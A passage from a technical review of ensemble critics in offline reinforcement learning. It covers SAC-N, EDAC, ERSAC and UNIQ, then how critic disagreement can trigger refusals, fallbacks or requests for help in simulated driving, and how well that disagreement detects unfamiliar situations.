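| Aligned | More acceleration | 0.98, 1, 0.98 | 0.01 | +0.98 |
| Aligned | More steering | −0.17, 0, 0.17 | 0.14 | −0.17 |
| Diverse | More acceleration | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.71 | −0.5 |
| Diverse | More steering | 0, 0.87, −0.87 | 0.71 | −0.87 |

When their gradients are aligned, all three critics assign higher values to harder acceleration. Taking the minimum hardly lowers these values, so the actor accelerates harder than in any of the data. When the gradients are diverse, a step in any direction lowers the minimum by at least 0.5, which discourages the actor from changing its action.

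A larger ensemble helps here because it raises c(N) and is more likely to include a critic whose gradient points in a different direction. Both effects grow slowly with N, which may be why hopper-medium needed so many critics.

### EDAC's diversity loss

EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic) makes the gradients differ directly. The ideal would be to maximise the smallest of the d variances, but computing it during training is expensive. An and colleagues maximise the total instead, which amounts to making the average gradient as short as possible. They add this term to the critics' loss for each recorded action:

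(η/(N − 1)) · Σ ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩, summed over all pairs i ≠ j

The gradients again have length 1, so each inner product is a cosine similarity, and η sets the strength of the term. With η = 0, EDAC is the same as SAC-N. The computation grows only linearly with N, because the sum over pairs can be calculated from the sum of the gradients.

Maximising the total variance works if the gradients spread out evenly, because every direction then has a variance of 1/d, which is the largest possible value for the smallest variance. But the total also reaches its maximum of 1 if half the critics' gradients point towards more acceleration and half towards less, even though the critics then agree completely about small changes in steering.

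On hopper-medium, 50 critics scored 7.3 without the diversity term (η = 0) and 101.6 with it (η = 1). The term therefore had the same effect as adding several hundred critics.

### Scores, ensemble sizes and cost

The table gives average D4RL scores over four training runs, with the number of critics in brackets for the two ensemble methods. The last row covers 18 datasets from three simulated robots.

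| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 43.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| hopper-medium | 54.1 | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| walker2d-medium | 70.9 | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 (20) | 92.5 (10) |
| hopper-random | 3.7 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 31.3 (500) | 25.3 (50) |
| Average of 18 | 49.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

EDAC scored about the same as SAC-N with far fewer critics. Both methods chose actions further from the recorded ones than CQL did, which fits their aim of penalising such actions only when their value is uncertain. CQL scored lower than both, and giving it more critics did not change that. Its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 with 2 critics to 43.7 with 100.

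Diversity mattered more on a small dataset of 25 human demonstrations (5,000 steps) in which a 24-joint robot hand turns a pen. SAC-N scored 9.5, behaviour cloning 25.8 and EDAC 52.1. But EDAC needed η = 1,000 there, compared with 0 to 5 for the walking and running robots. No method made much progress on some of the other hand tasks, such as moving a ball.

Large ensembles cost less time than their size suggests, because a graphics card can run the critics in parallel. An and colleagues measured 1,000 training steps on hopper-medium:

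| Method | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, 2 critics | 21.4 | 1.3 |
| CQL | 38.2 | 1.4 |
| SAC-N, 500 critics | 44.1 | 5.1 |
| EDAC, 50 critics | 30.8 | 1.8 |

A less visible drawback is that N and η need tuning. An and colleagues tried several values of each, and the best settings differed between robots and datasets. Someone who has only recordings of real drivers cannot safely try several settings on the road to find out which works.

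### A spread that the designer sets

A method can earn high returns because its penalty keeps the actor near good data, even if the size of the critics' disagreement means little. The best evidence for this comes from EDAC's own experiments. On walker2d-expert, An and colleagues compared EDAC with a more obvious way to create diversity, rewarding the critics for disagreeing about recorded actions. The returns here are raw scores, not D4RL percentages.

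| Method | Spread on recorded actions | Spread on random actions | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding spread, weight 100 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 20 |
| Rewarding spread, weight 200 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 368 |
| EDAC | 1.2 | 10.5 | 5,236 |

Rewarding spread with a weight of 200 produced the largest spread on random actions, but the spread on recorded actions was almost as large, so an alarm based on it would go off for nearly every action. With EDAC, the spread on random actions was about nine times that on recorded ones. An alarm threshold between the two averages, 1.2 and 10.5, might separate the groups well, although individual actions could overlap. The comparison did not measure errors, so it cannot show whether the spread is also calibrated.

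EDAC's spread may also be poorly calibrated, because the diversity loss makes critics disagree around every recorded action, however much data lies nearby. The parameter η controls how strongly it does so. On hopper-random, whose recorded actions cover the whole range, the score with 50 critics fell steadily as η rose, from 25.3 at η = 0 to 6.7 at η = 1 and 1.9 at η = 5. This is probably because few actions in this dataset are unfamiliar, so the added disagreement penalised actions that the critics could have judged well. On hopper-medium-replay, η = 5 cut the score from 101.0 to 20.6.

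The critics in SAC-N and EDAC also share a target, so their spread leaves out uncertainty about later states, which MSG's independent targets preserve. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out a more basic problem with a family of methods that includes SAC-N. The training loss is lowest when all the critics give identical estimates for the recorded actions, so the disagreement can disappear. Stopping training early or adding fixed priors can prevent this, but the remaining spread then depends partly on those choices.

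### High scores with two critics

ReBRAC, a 2023 method, uses only two critics. According to *UNIQ*, it combines them with layer normalisation, additional regularisation and careful tuning. *UNIQ* also lists published scores for nine D4RL datasets, on which ReBRAC averages 89.7, EDAC 92.9 and SAC-N 83.5. ReBRAC scores higher than EDAC on two of the nine.

With two critics, c(N) is only 0.6, so most of ReBRAC's caution probably comes from something other than disagreement. Its scores show that an offline agent can do nearly as well as EDAC without a large ensemble. They also weaken any argument that the critics' spread is informative because the agent earns high returns.

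The same list gives SAC-N a score of 40.8 on hopper-medium, the dataset that needed 500 critics, while An and colleagues reported 100.3. SAC-N's result on this dataset evidently depends a great deal on how researchers run it.

### Ten critics for little more than the price of one

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared in a journal in 2024, keeps SAC-N's minimum but makes the ensemble cheaper. All K members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Member k multiplies it, entry by entry, by a matrix built from two short vectors of its own:

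Wₖ = W ∘ (vₖsₖᵀ)

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. Ten separate critics would need 655,360 weights for this layer, while ten members of the shared network need 65,536 + 10 × 512 = 70,656. Random signs in the vectors make the members differ at the start, so the method needs no diversity loss.

The shared network averaged 83.6 on 15 D4RL datasets, against 71.2 for EDAC with ten critics. But in An and colleagues' own runs, EDAC averaged 82.9 on the same datasets. About half of the difference between the two EDAC averages comes from the hopper datasets, for which An and colleagues used 50 critics. Most of the rest comes from walker2d-expert, where EDAC scored 115.1 in their runs and 57.8 in the later comparison, although both used ten critics. The shared network leads the original EDAC results by only 0.7 points, so its main advantage is that it needs fewer computing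 resources.

An experiment on walker2d-medium-expert shows how strongly the number of members controls caution.

| Members | c(N) | Score | Average Q-value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 5 | 1.19 | 92.9 | 410 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 112.8 | 373 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 23 | −5 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 1.88 | 0.4 | −2 × 10¹² |

Two members were too few to stop runaway overestimation, and 20 caused runaway underestimation. The formula's multiplier rises by only a fifth between 10 and 20 members, but every target includes the penalty again, so it can build up. Doubling the ensemble from 10 to 20 members to get a more precise warning would have ruined the policy.

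The paper's direct test of uncertainty uses a one-dimensional curve. The network was trained on inputs between −7 and 7, and its members disagreed increasingly as the test inputs moved out towards −10 and 10. This is the expected pattern, but fitting a curve is much simpler than estimating the value of a robot's actions.

### Uncertainty about several actions at once

SAC-N takes the minimum across critics separately for each action, so its pessimistic estimate of a policy's value can combine estimates from different critics. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. One critic's estimates for the actions are 10 and 2, and the other's are 2 and 10. SAC-N uses 2 for both actions, which gives the policy a value of 2, although either critic alone would give it a value of 6.

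Chenreddy and Delage avoid this by treating the values of all actions in a state as a single list. Their method, ERSAC, defines a set of plausible lists and evaluates the policy on the worst one. They compare three shapes of set:

- A *box* allows any combination of values between each action's lowest and highest estimates. They prove that this is equivalent to SAC-N.
- A *convex hull* allows only weighted averages of the critics' lists. The worst case is then the single critic that rates the policy lowest, which gives 6 in the example.
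- An *ellipsoid* is centred on the mean list and takes its shape from the way the estimates vary together. It gives the policy's mean value minus a multiple of √(πᵀΣπ), where π lists the action probabilities and Σ is the covariance matrix of the estimates.

They also replaced the ensemble with an *epinet*, a single network that takes the state and a random input, and gives a different list of values for each random input. This version includes a fixed random prior, much like those Osband and colleagues added to their critics.

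For their tests, Chenreddy and Delage generated datasets with cautious, neutral and bold policies. A cautious policy rarely tries risky actions, so even a large dataset from it may leave the values of those actions uncertain. The table gives average returns on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, scaled so that 100 matches the reference policy.

| Recorded steps | SAC-N (box) | Ellipsoid, ensemble | Ellipsoid, epinet |
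|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 97 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 101 | 102 |
| 100,000 | 98 | 104 | 106 |

The ellipsoid helped most when data were scarce. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the gain with 1,000 steps was much smaller, from 76 to 79, and with 100,000 steps every version scored 100. ERSAC works only with a finite list of actions, so these results do not apply directly to the D4RL robots. The experiments also measured returns, not whether the plausible sets contained the true values as often as they should.

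### What conformal calibration calibrates

*UNIQ* (2026) is the only method here that aims to calibrate the spread. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that takes errors on held-out data and finds a limit that new errors will rarely exceed. The method first trains several networks to estimate the value of a state, V(s).

1. It sets aside 20% of the dataset.
2. For each held-out record, it computes the residual |r + γV̄(s′) − V̄(s)|, where V̄ is the ensemble mean. The residual measures how well the values of successive states fit together.
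3. It finds the limit q̂ that a fraction 1 − δ of the residuals stay below.
4. It divides the spread at each state by q̂ and learns more cautiously where the result is high.

If new records come from the same source as the held-out ones, their residuals stay below q̂ with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This guarantee doesn't cover the spread or the error in the values, and residuals can be small even when the values are wrong, provided they are wrong in a consistent way. The guarantee also no longer applies when a policy leaves the familiar data, because the new records then come from a different source.

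Dividing by q̂ makes the spread comparable between tasks with different reward scales, which is useful for setting a threshold. It doesn't change the ranking of states within a task, because every state's spread is divided by the same number. If q̂ is 4, for example, spreads of 2 and 6 become 0.5 and 1.5. *UNIQ* describes the step as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. Its spread is also computed for each state rather than each action, so slowing down behind the van and driving over the verge would get the same warning.

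The full method averaged 59.4 on four D4RL datasets, with one training run each. Without the rescaling it averaged 45.2, so using the unscaled spread hurt learning considerably. A version with a single ensemble member averaged 59.1, almost as high as the full method, even though the spread of a single network is zero in every state and an alarm based on it would never have gone off.

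## Turning disagreement into a refusal or a request for help

An agent can respond to disagreement among its critics by refusing an action, stopping, or asking someone else to decide. Each requires a rule for how much disagreement is too much and a safe alternative to the doubtful action. Much of the direct evidence comes from simulated driving, where the safe alternative was usually to brake.

### A threshold for each action

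Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020), in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a simple rule for a trained agent with ten critics. In each state, the agent takes four steps:

1. It computes the coefficient of variation (spread divided by mean) for every action.
2. It excludes every action whose coefficient is above a fixed threshold.
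3. It takes the remaining action with the highest mean.
4. If no action remains, it takes a predefined fallback action.

In the five-critic example, a threshold of 0.2 excludes driving over the gravel verge, which has a coefficient of 0.47. Slowing down (0.014) and pulling out in front of the lorry (−0.011) both remain, and the car slows down because that action has the higher mean.

However, the rule sets no lower limit on the mean. If the agent could not slow down, it would pull out in front of the lorry, even though that action has a mean of −8, because it would be the only remaining action that passes the test. The agent would not use the fallback, which requires every action to fail the test.

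### Setting the threshold from familiar driving

Hoel and his co-authors set the threshold above the coefficients that the agent's actions usually had in ordinary traffic. To find these values, they regularly ran 100 test episodes during training and recorded the coefficient of each action the agent took. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) used the same procedure for a different task in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* and got a threshold ten times as high.

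| | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Main rewards | Up to 1 per step for speed, −10 for a collision | 1 for reaching the other side, −1 for a collision |
| Coefficient in familiar episodes | Settled at about 0.01 | Mean 0.04, 99th percentile 0.15 |
| Threshold | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Fallback | Stay in lane and brake at 4 m/s² | Give way, braking harder than usual if necessary |

This procedure limits false alarms in familiar traffic, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions fall below the threshold. Even a low false-alarm rate per decision can add up over an episode. The intersection agent made four decisions a second for up to 20 seconds, or up to 80 per episode. If 0.5% of decisions exceeded the threshold independently, about a third of the longest episodes would contain at least one alarm. In practice alarms probably cluster, so fewer episodes would contain one.

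The procedure also covers only the actions the agent chose. Other actions often had higher coefficients, presumably because the agent had tried them less. An emergency manoeuvre that the agent rarely needs may therefore fail the test when it is useful. A predefined fallback avoids this problem because the agent can take it without using the critics.

### Oncoming, stopped and speeding vehicles

The highway agent controlled a 16-metre truck on a three-lane one-way road with 25 cars, whose target speeds ranged from 15 to 35 m/s. It could change lanes, adjust its speed gently or brake hard. Each of its critics had a fixed random prior and trained on its own random half of the data. After five million training steps, Hoel and colleagues tested the agent in situations absent from its training and compared it with a single-critic agent.

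With an oncoming vehicle, the coefficient was consistently above 0.2, ten times the threshold.

In another test, a stopped vehicle was 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The single-critic agent braked too late and hit the vehicle. The ensemble's mean estimate also favoured keeping the current speed at first, but once the vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, the coefficient rose above the threshold and the truck braked hard. From 25 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² stops the truck in 78 metres, well within the sensor range. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² would have taken 313 metres.

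In the third test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the lane the truck needed for overtaking. The single-critic agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble agent also gave changing lanes the highest value, but with a coefficient above 0.025. Staying in lane and braking gently had a coefficient of about 0.015, so the truck did that and overtook after the car had passed. The margin was small, and a threshold of 0.01 would have ruled out gentle braking as well.

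These tests show that the rule can work, but they were illustrative scenarios rather than a sample of unfamiliar traffic, so they don't measure how often the rule misses dangers or stops unnecessarily. Hard braking was also available and safe in the scenarios that Hoel and colleagues described in detail. An unfamiliar situation in which braking caused the accident would have been a much harder test.

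### Collisions with and without the rule

The intersection study measured collisions over many episodes. The agent had to cross one or two streams of traffic with up to four other cars, and it could take the right of way, give way or follow one of the cars. The other cars drove at 8 to 12 m/s during training. Three quarters of the other cars continued through the intersection whatever the agent did.

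The trained agent still had occasional collisions in familiar traffic without the rule, but it had none in the test episodes with the rule. In one of the collisions, the agent braked too late, even though the coefficient had risen well before the impact. Hoel and colleagues suggest that such situations are rare in the training data, so the critics never learn to cancel their random priors there. The rule may therefore help with rare events as well as new ones.

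The evidence for this is limited because the familiar test used the same 100 fixed episodes that were used to set the threshold. Even if 100 fresh episodes produced no collisions, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%.

The researchers then set the other cars to a fixed speed between 10 and 20 m/s. The rule prevented most collisions at the unfamiliar speeds, and the agent used the fallback in more episodes as the speed rose. In one case a car approached at 20 m/s, and both the ensemble and a single-critic agent expected to cross in front of it. The ensemble's coefficients exceeded the threshold for every action while there was still time to brake.

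In their later study of quantile critics, Hoel and colleagues ran a larger test, with five trained agents and 1,000 familiar episodes each. The agents had a limit on the variance of outcomes, and one version also had a limit on disagreement between critics. Adding the second limit reduced collisions from 0.3% of episodes to 0.0% and increased the average crossing time from 47.2 to 48.9 seconds.

They also tested an ordinary critic ensemble with crossing cars driving at up to 25 m/s, compared with 15 m/s in training. A strict limit on disagreement kept collisions close to zero, but more episodes ran out of time before the truck had crossed. The truck can avoid collisions by not crossing, so a collision rate means little without the number of completed crossings.

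Ensemble size and prior scale made little difference to performance in familiar traffic, but both had to be large enough for the agent to detect danger in unfamiliar traffic. A designer who tunes them only on familiar traffic could therefore set them too low without noticing.

### What the coefficient of variation gets wrong

A spread of 0.5 gives a coefficient of 0.05 when the mean is 10, but 5 when the mean is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent accepts the first action and refuses the second, although the critics disagree by the same amount about both.

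We should expect means near zero in the intersection task. The reward is 1 for reaching the other side and −1 for a collision, so an action that is equally likely to lead to either has a value of about 0. Refusing that action would be sensible because of its low value, not because of any disagreement. A falling mean may also explain part of the coefficient's rise before the collision, but the researchers plotted only the ratio, so we can't tell from the plot.

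A negative mean causes a different error. Suppose one action has a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05, and another has a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 0.5. Their coefficients are 0.5 and −1. The published rule excludes the first action because its coefficient is above 0.2 and accepts the second, which is worse and more uncertain. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean would exclude both and trigger the fallback, but would not solve the problem with means near zero.

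Adding a constant to the rewards can also reverse a refusal. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. This doesn't change which action is best, but for the action with a mean of 10 and a spread of 0.5, it lowers the coefficient from 0.05 to 0.5/110, or about 0.0045. The highway threshold of 0.02 would exclude this action before the change and allow it afterwards.

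The highway task has high Q-values because the agent earns up to 1 for each step and learns as if collision-free episodes never end. If an action's mean Q-value is 100, a threshold of 0.02 allows a spread of 2, but only 1 if slow traffic halves the mean.

### Other ways to score disagreement

An engineer could instead use the raw spread, divide the spread by the range of possible rewards, or count how many critics prefer each action. The table shows these scores for driving over the verge, assuming a task that never ends, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −100 and 20.

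| Score for the verge | Original rewards | 1 added to every reward | Every reward multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.47 | 0.043 | 0.47 |
| Raw spread | 4.7 | 4.7 | 47 |
| Spread divided by reward range | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| Critics that prefer it to slowing down | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The raw spread is a reasonable choice within one task if the rewards stay fixed. In a later study, Hoel and colleagues used its square, the variance, and noted that the right limit depends closely on the size of the rewards.

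Dividing by the reward range solves this problem but makes the score depend on the most extreme reward, however rare. If the designer raises the collision penalty from 100 to 1,000, the range grows from 120 to 1,020. An action that cannot lead to a collision may have the same spread as before, yet its score falls to about an eighth of its previous value.

Counting how many critics rank each action highest shows whether their disagreement affects the decision. Suppose five critics value one action at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and each values a second action 2 points lower. Both actions have a spread of 1.4, but every critic ranks the first higher. The disagreement therefore doesn't affect which action the agent should choose, although the return from either action is still uncertain.

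If the critics agree on which action is better, that is enough to choose between two actions, but not to decide whether to stop. All five critics could agree that swerving is better than continuing even when both actions lead somewhere unfamiliar. The critics can also split when the choice barely matters, as when two actions are worth 10 and 10.01. A useful alarm should therefore depend on both the size of the disagreement and its effect on the choice.

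### What refusing, stopping and handing over require

*Refusing a single action* requires another action that is familiar and good enough. In the speeding-car test, the truck could stay in its lane. At the junction, if the only familiar alternative is to pull out in front of the lorry, refusing to use the verge makes matters worse. The agent therefore needs a minimum acceptable Q-value as well as a maximum spread across the ensemble.

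*Stopping* requires a fallback that is safe in every state where an alarm can occur. Hoel and colleagues explain that a truck that always stopped when uncertain could end up standing in the intersection and cause more collisions. In the later intersection study, the truck therefore stopped only if it could do so before the intersection. Otherwise it followed the agent's original recommendation despite the uncertainty, so an alarm that came too late for the truck to stop was of little use.

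Unlike the highway rule, their later rule checks only the action with the highest mean and switches directly to the fallback if the critics disagree about it. This avoids choosing a familiar but bad second option, though the truck may stop when a good alternative is available.

Handing over control requires a helper who is available, understands the situation and can respond in time. In the stopped-vehicle test, the truck was moving at 25 m/s when it detected the vehicle 200 metres ahead. It needed 78 metres to stop, which left 122 metres, or about five seconds, for someone else to take over and decide. If the helper might take longer, the truck has to start braking while it waits, so a handover also needs a safe fallback.

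None of the driving studies tested a handover. In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning*, Hoel (2021) assumed that a separate safety layer would always monitor the agent's decisions. He treated safety guarantees and the move from simulation to real roads as outside the scope of the work.

### Asking a teacher during training

In *action advising*, an agent that is still learning asks a teacher which action to take. The teacher may be a person or a trained program, and can usually give only a limited amount of advice. *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal et al., 2020) used critic disagreement to decide when to ask.

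Da Silva and colleagues used an agent with five output heads that estimated Q-values separately. In each state, the agent computed the variance across heads for every action and averaged these variances over the actions. If the average exceeded a threshold and the teacher was available, the agent followed the teacher's advice. They set the threshold at 0.11 for a small grid world and 0.1 for the Atari game Pong.

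In the grid world, the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes, and could receive advice from an optimal policy for up to 700 steps. It learned about as well as an agent using the best alternative method, which asks for advice where the *teacher's* Q-values differ most between actions. But it used less advice and did not need the teacher to watch all the time. In Pong, where the teacher was a previously trained agent, the agent did better than with the alternative methods and again used less advice.

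These results show that disagreement can identify where a teacher's help speeds up learning, but not that the agent asks for help before dangerous actions. Averaging over actions would also make the score a poor warning of danger. If one of four actions has a variance of 0.4 and the others have 0.01, the average is 0.1075, just under the threshold of 0.11, so the agent could take the uncertain action without asking.

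Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020) noted in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* that critics can come to agree while the agent's policy is still poor. If the teacher is absent early in training, the agent may settle on a mediocre strategy and then ignore the teacher who arrives later. The replay buffer also causes a delay, because a new experience affects the critics only after the agent has trained on it often enough.

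Ilhan and colleagues solved this by having the agent ask for advice according to how new the advice would be. To measure this, they trained one network to reproduce the output of a fixed random network. Its error is low for states similar to those it has trained on, and they trained it only on states in which the teacher had given advice. The agent's own experience therefore cannot make it stop asking. In a grid world and five simplified Atari games, this method matched the best existing ones and clearly outperformed them where they were likely to fail, such as when the teacher arrived late.

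Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed threshold with one that adapts to the uncertainty the agent has seen so far. They measured uncertainty by running a second network with dropout 100 times per state. The agent also learned to imitate the teacher, and could use the imitation once its supply of advice ran out.

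An adaptive threshold does not have to be retuned for each reward scale, but it could rise along with the uncertainty if conditions slowly became less familiar during deployment. In five Atari games, the method performed well but did not beat the best existing method for reusing advice. Nuttall (2022) pointed out that researchers commonly used ensemble variance to decide when to ask for help but had rarely compared it with other measures.

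### Making help one of the actions

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) made asking for help an ordinary action with its own reward instead of using an uncertainty threshold. They trained the agent to be pessimistic about rewards it was unsure of.

In the researchers' first task, the agent had to recognise handwritten digits. Choosing the right digit earned 1, choosing a wrong one earned 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25. The researchers then showed the agent pictures of clothing or letters, for which none of the ten digits was a sensible answer.

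The experiment used 2,000 neural networks trained to predict the reward of each action. Each task ended after one action, so the expected reward was the same as the Q-value. The networks all predicted 0.25 for asking for help, because it had always earned that amount, but their predictions for the digits differed when the picture was unfamiliar. Suppose that for a picture of a boot, five networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0 and 0.2 for the answer "5". The mean is 0.4, which is more than 0.25, so an agent that maximises the average guesses "5". The lowest estimate is 0, which is less than 0.25, so a pessimistic agent asks for help.

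In practice, the method drew 20 networks at random, found the one under which the current policy did worst, and adjusted the policy to do better under that network. It repeated this 100 times. When the researchers trained a policy separately for each new picture, the most cautious version asked for help on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters, compared with about 2% and 1% for a policy based on a single network. The most cautious version asked for help on only 2% of familiar digits.

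The agent asked for help far less often when one policy had to cover all the new pictures at once, on 29% of clothing pictures and 6% of letters. In that case, the worst network was the one with the lowest *average* reward over all the pictures. A network that gives a low value to a guess about a boot may give a high value to a guess about a shirt, so the errors partly cancel. An agent that is pessimistic about its average performance can therefore still be overconfident about individual decisions.

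Some of the letters the agent failed to ask about, such as O and S, looked like digits. Failing to ask is harmless if a letter only resembles a number, but it shows that the method depends on the networks disagreeing.

### Paying for help instead of setting a threshold

The same idea could work with a lower confidence bound on Q-values. Suppose asking for help at the junction has a value of 8. With λ = 1, the lower bound is 9.86 for slowing down, 5.3 for driving over the verge and −8.09 for pulling out in front of the lorry. The car slows down without asking, because 9.86 is greater than 8. If it cannot slow down, it asks for help, whereas the rule based on the coefficient of variation would send it in front of the lorry.

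This comparison also avoids the problems with reward scales. Multiplying all rewards by ten, including the reward for help, multiplies every number in the comparison by ten, so the order stays the same. Adding a constant to all Q-values doesn't change the order either. The designer still has to choose λ and the value of help. The car asks all the time if that value is too high, and only when every other option scores very low if it is too low.

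The agent also needs enough data to learn the value of asking for help. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the digit task with slightly noisy rewards and only 1% of the training pictures. Greater pessimism no longer made the agent more likely to ask, because the networks had not learned that help reliably earned a small reward. With 10% of the pictures, the method worked again.

In another version, help was available only when the picture contained a certain signal. Asking without the signal carried the same penalty as the worst wrong answer. The cautious agents asked for help with clothing pictures when the signal was present, but never when it was absent, where they chose answers with smaller penalties. This version is closer to a real handover, where the agent has to know whether anyone is there to take control.

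The researchers also tested a small driving game without a help action. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one was larger at higher speeds. When obstacles first appeared on the road, the most pessimistic agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while agents that relied on average estimates almost always drove at full speed. Some of the reward networks had generalised the penalty from the ditch to the road, and the pessimistic agents gave those networks more weight.

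The driving agents knew exactly how the car and obstacles would move and were uncertain only about the rewards. The method also stored a separate policy entry for each state and calculated the policy's value exactly in every round of training. Critics for a real vehicle also have to estimate the effects of uncertain movements, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe caution about such movements as an open problem in both theory and practice.

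## How well disagreement detects unfamiliar situations and coming failures

Refusing an action or asking for help only works if the critics disagree at the right moments. Some researchers have tested this by changing an agent's surroundings and checking whether disagreement rose. Others have checked whether it rose shortly before a failure. An ensemble can be good at detecting changed surroundings but poor at predicting failures, because agents often cope with unfamiliar situations and sometimes fail in familiar ones.

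### Moving the start and the goal

Rearranging a map is a simple way to create an unfamiliar situation. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a grid of 12 columns and 4 rows with a wall down the middle. The agent always started in the left half, with the goal in the right half. After training, the researchers swapped the start and goal sides, so the agent had to walk from right to left.

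The ensemble was a network with ten output heads, each trained on a random fifth of the records. One version also had a fixed random prior. The alternative, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs a single network several times with random parts switched off and uses the variance of its outputs as the uncertainty. For each episode, the researchers averaged the uncertainty of the actions the agent chose.

With the ten heads, uncertainty was higher on the reversed grid than on the familiar one throughout 10,000 training episodes, and the prior widened the gap. With dropout, uncertainty was sometimes higher on the familiar grid during training. The study reported averages over 30 runs and no detection score, so we can't tell how many individual decisions an alarm based on uncertainty would have classified correctly.

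In a follow-up study, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) added an alarm threshold. Their method, UBOOD, classifies a decision as unfamiliar if its uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above the average for the training data. They tested it on the grid and on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and changed both in small steps. The mildest change to the grid shifted the possible start and goal positions by one column each, and the fifth shifted them by five. In LunarLander, they moved the landing pad from the upper left towards the lower right.

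They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) and *recall* (the share of unfamiliar decisions that set off an alarm).

| Source of uncertainty | F1 on the grid | F1 on LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, with or without a prior | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Dropout, 40 or 80 runs | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The ensemble's F1 scores rose with the size of the change. The lowest, 0.674, came from the mildest new grid. That is hardly better than an alarm that sounds at every decision, which would score 0.667 if half the decisions were unfamiliar (a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1).

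The labels explain part of this weakness. On the mildest grid, four of the five start columns and four of the five goal columns also occurred in training, so 64% of the combinations were not new. UBOOD's score still dropped when it did not flag these combinations as unfamiliar, although the agent may have learned them well.

The threshold also allows many false alarms. If uncertainty in familiar situations follows a bell curve, about 16% of familiar decisions lie more than one standard deviation above the average. The F1 score can still be high when the test contains many unfamiliar cases. An alarm that catches every unfamiliar decision but also sounds for 16% of familiar ones has an F1 score of 0.93 if the two groups are equally large, and 0.01 if one decision in a thousand is unfamiliar.

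### Changed physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, altered quantities such as gravity, mass and length in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, and Pendulum, where it swings a pole upright. In the Atari game Pong, they added noise to the screen image, blurred it or reduced its resolution. They then tested detection only on versions where the trained agent failed.

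One study compared ensembles against dropout and DropConnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units. Its summary highlights the best of five trials, such as an AUC of 0.993 for the ensemble when the CartPole pole was four times its normal length. The ensemble's average over the five trials was 0.883, almost the same as DropConnect's 0.880.

Detection was much harder in Pendulum. The ensemble's best average was 0.602, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. DropConnect's best average was 0.636 and dropout's was 0.684, although each method had its best result on a different change.

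In Pong, the ensemble's performance depended on the type of corruption. The table gives the average AUC over five trials.

| Change to the image | Ensemble | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, medium | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest | 0.825 | 0.815 |
| Motion blur, medium | 0.897 | 0.695 |
| Motion blur, strongest | 0.834 | 0.665 |
| Reduced resolution, medium | 0.823 | 0.589 |
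| Reduced resolution, stronger | 0.634 | 0.558 |

Stronger noise was easier to detect, but stronger blur and lower resolution were harder, so spread did not always rise with the severity of the change. This may be because heavy blur or very low resolution hides the ball, and the networks all respond to what looks like an empty court. An ensemble that detects a mild camera fault may therefore miss a severe one.

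Ensemble disagreement may not immediately reveal a change in physics. CartPole's critics receive the positions and speeds of the cart and pole, but not the length of the pole or the strength of gravity, so they can detect a change in either only once it moves the system into states that were rare in training. Similarly, a car with worn brakes is in an unfamiliar situation, but its state may not show this until it brakes.

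An agent can also benefit from uncertainty estimates that are poor at detecting new situations. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro describe a 2019 study of obstacle avoidance in which several networks predicted the probability of a collision. The agent that took uncertainty into account handled new kinds of obstacles better, although its uncertainty did not rise much when it met them.

### Random noise instead of observations

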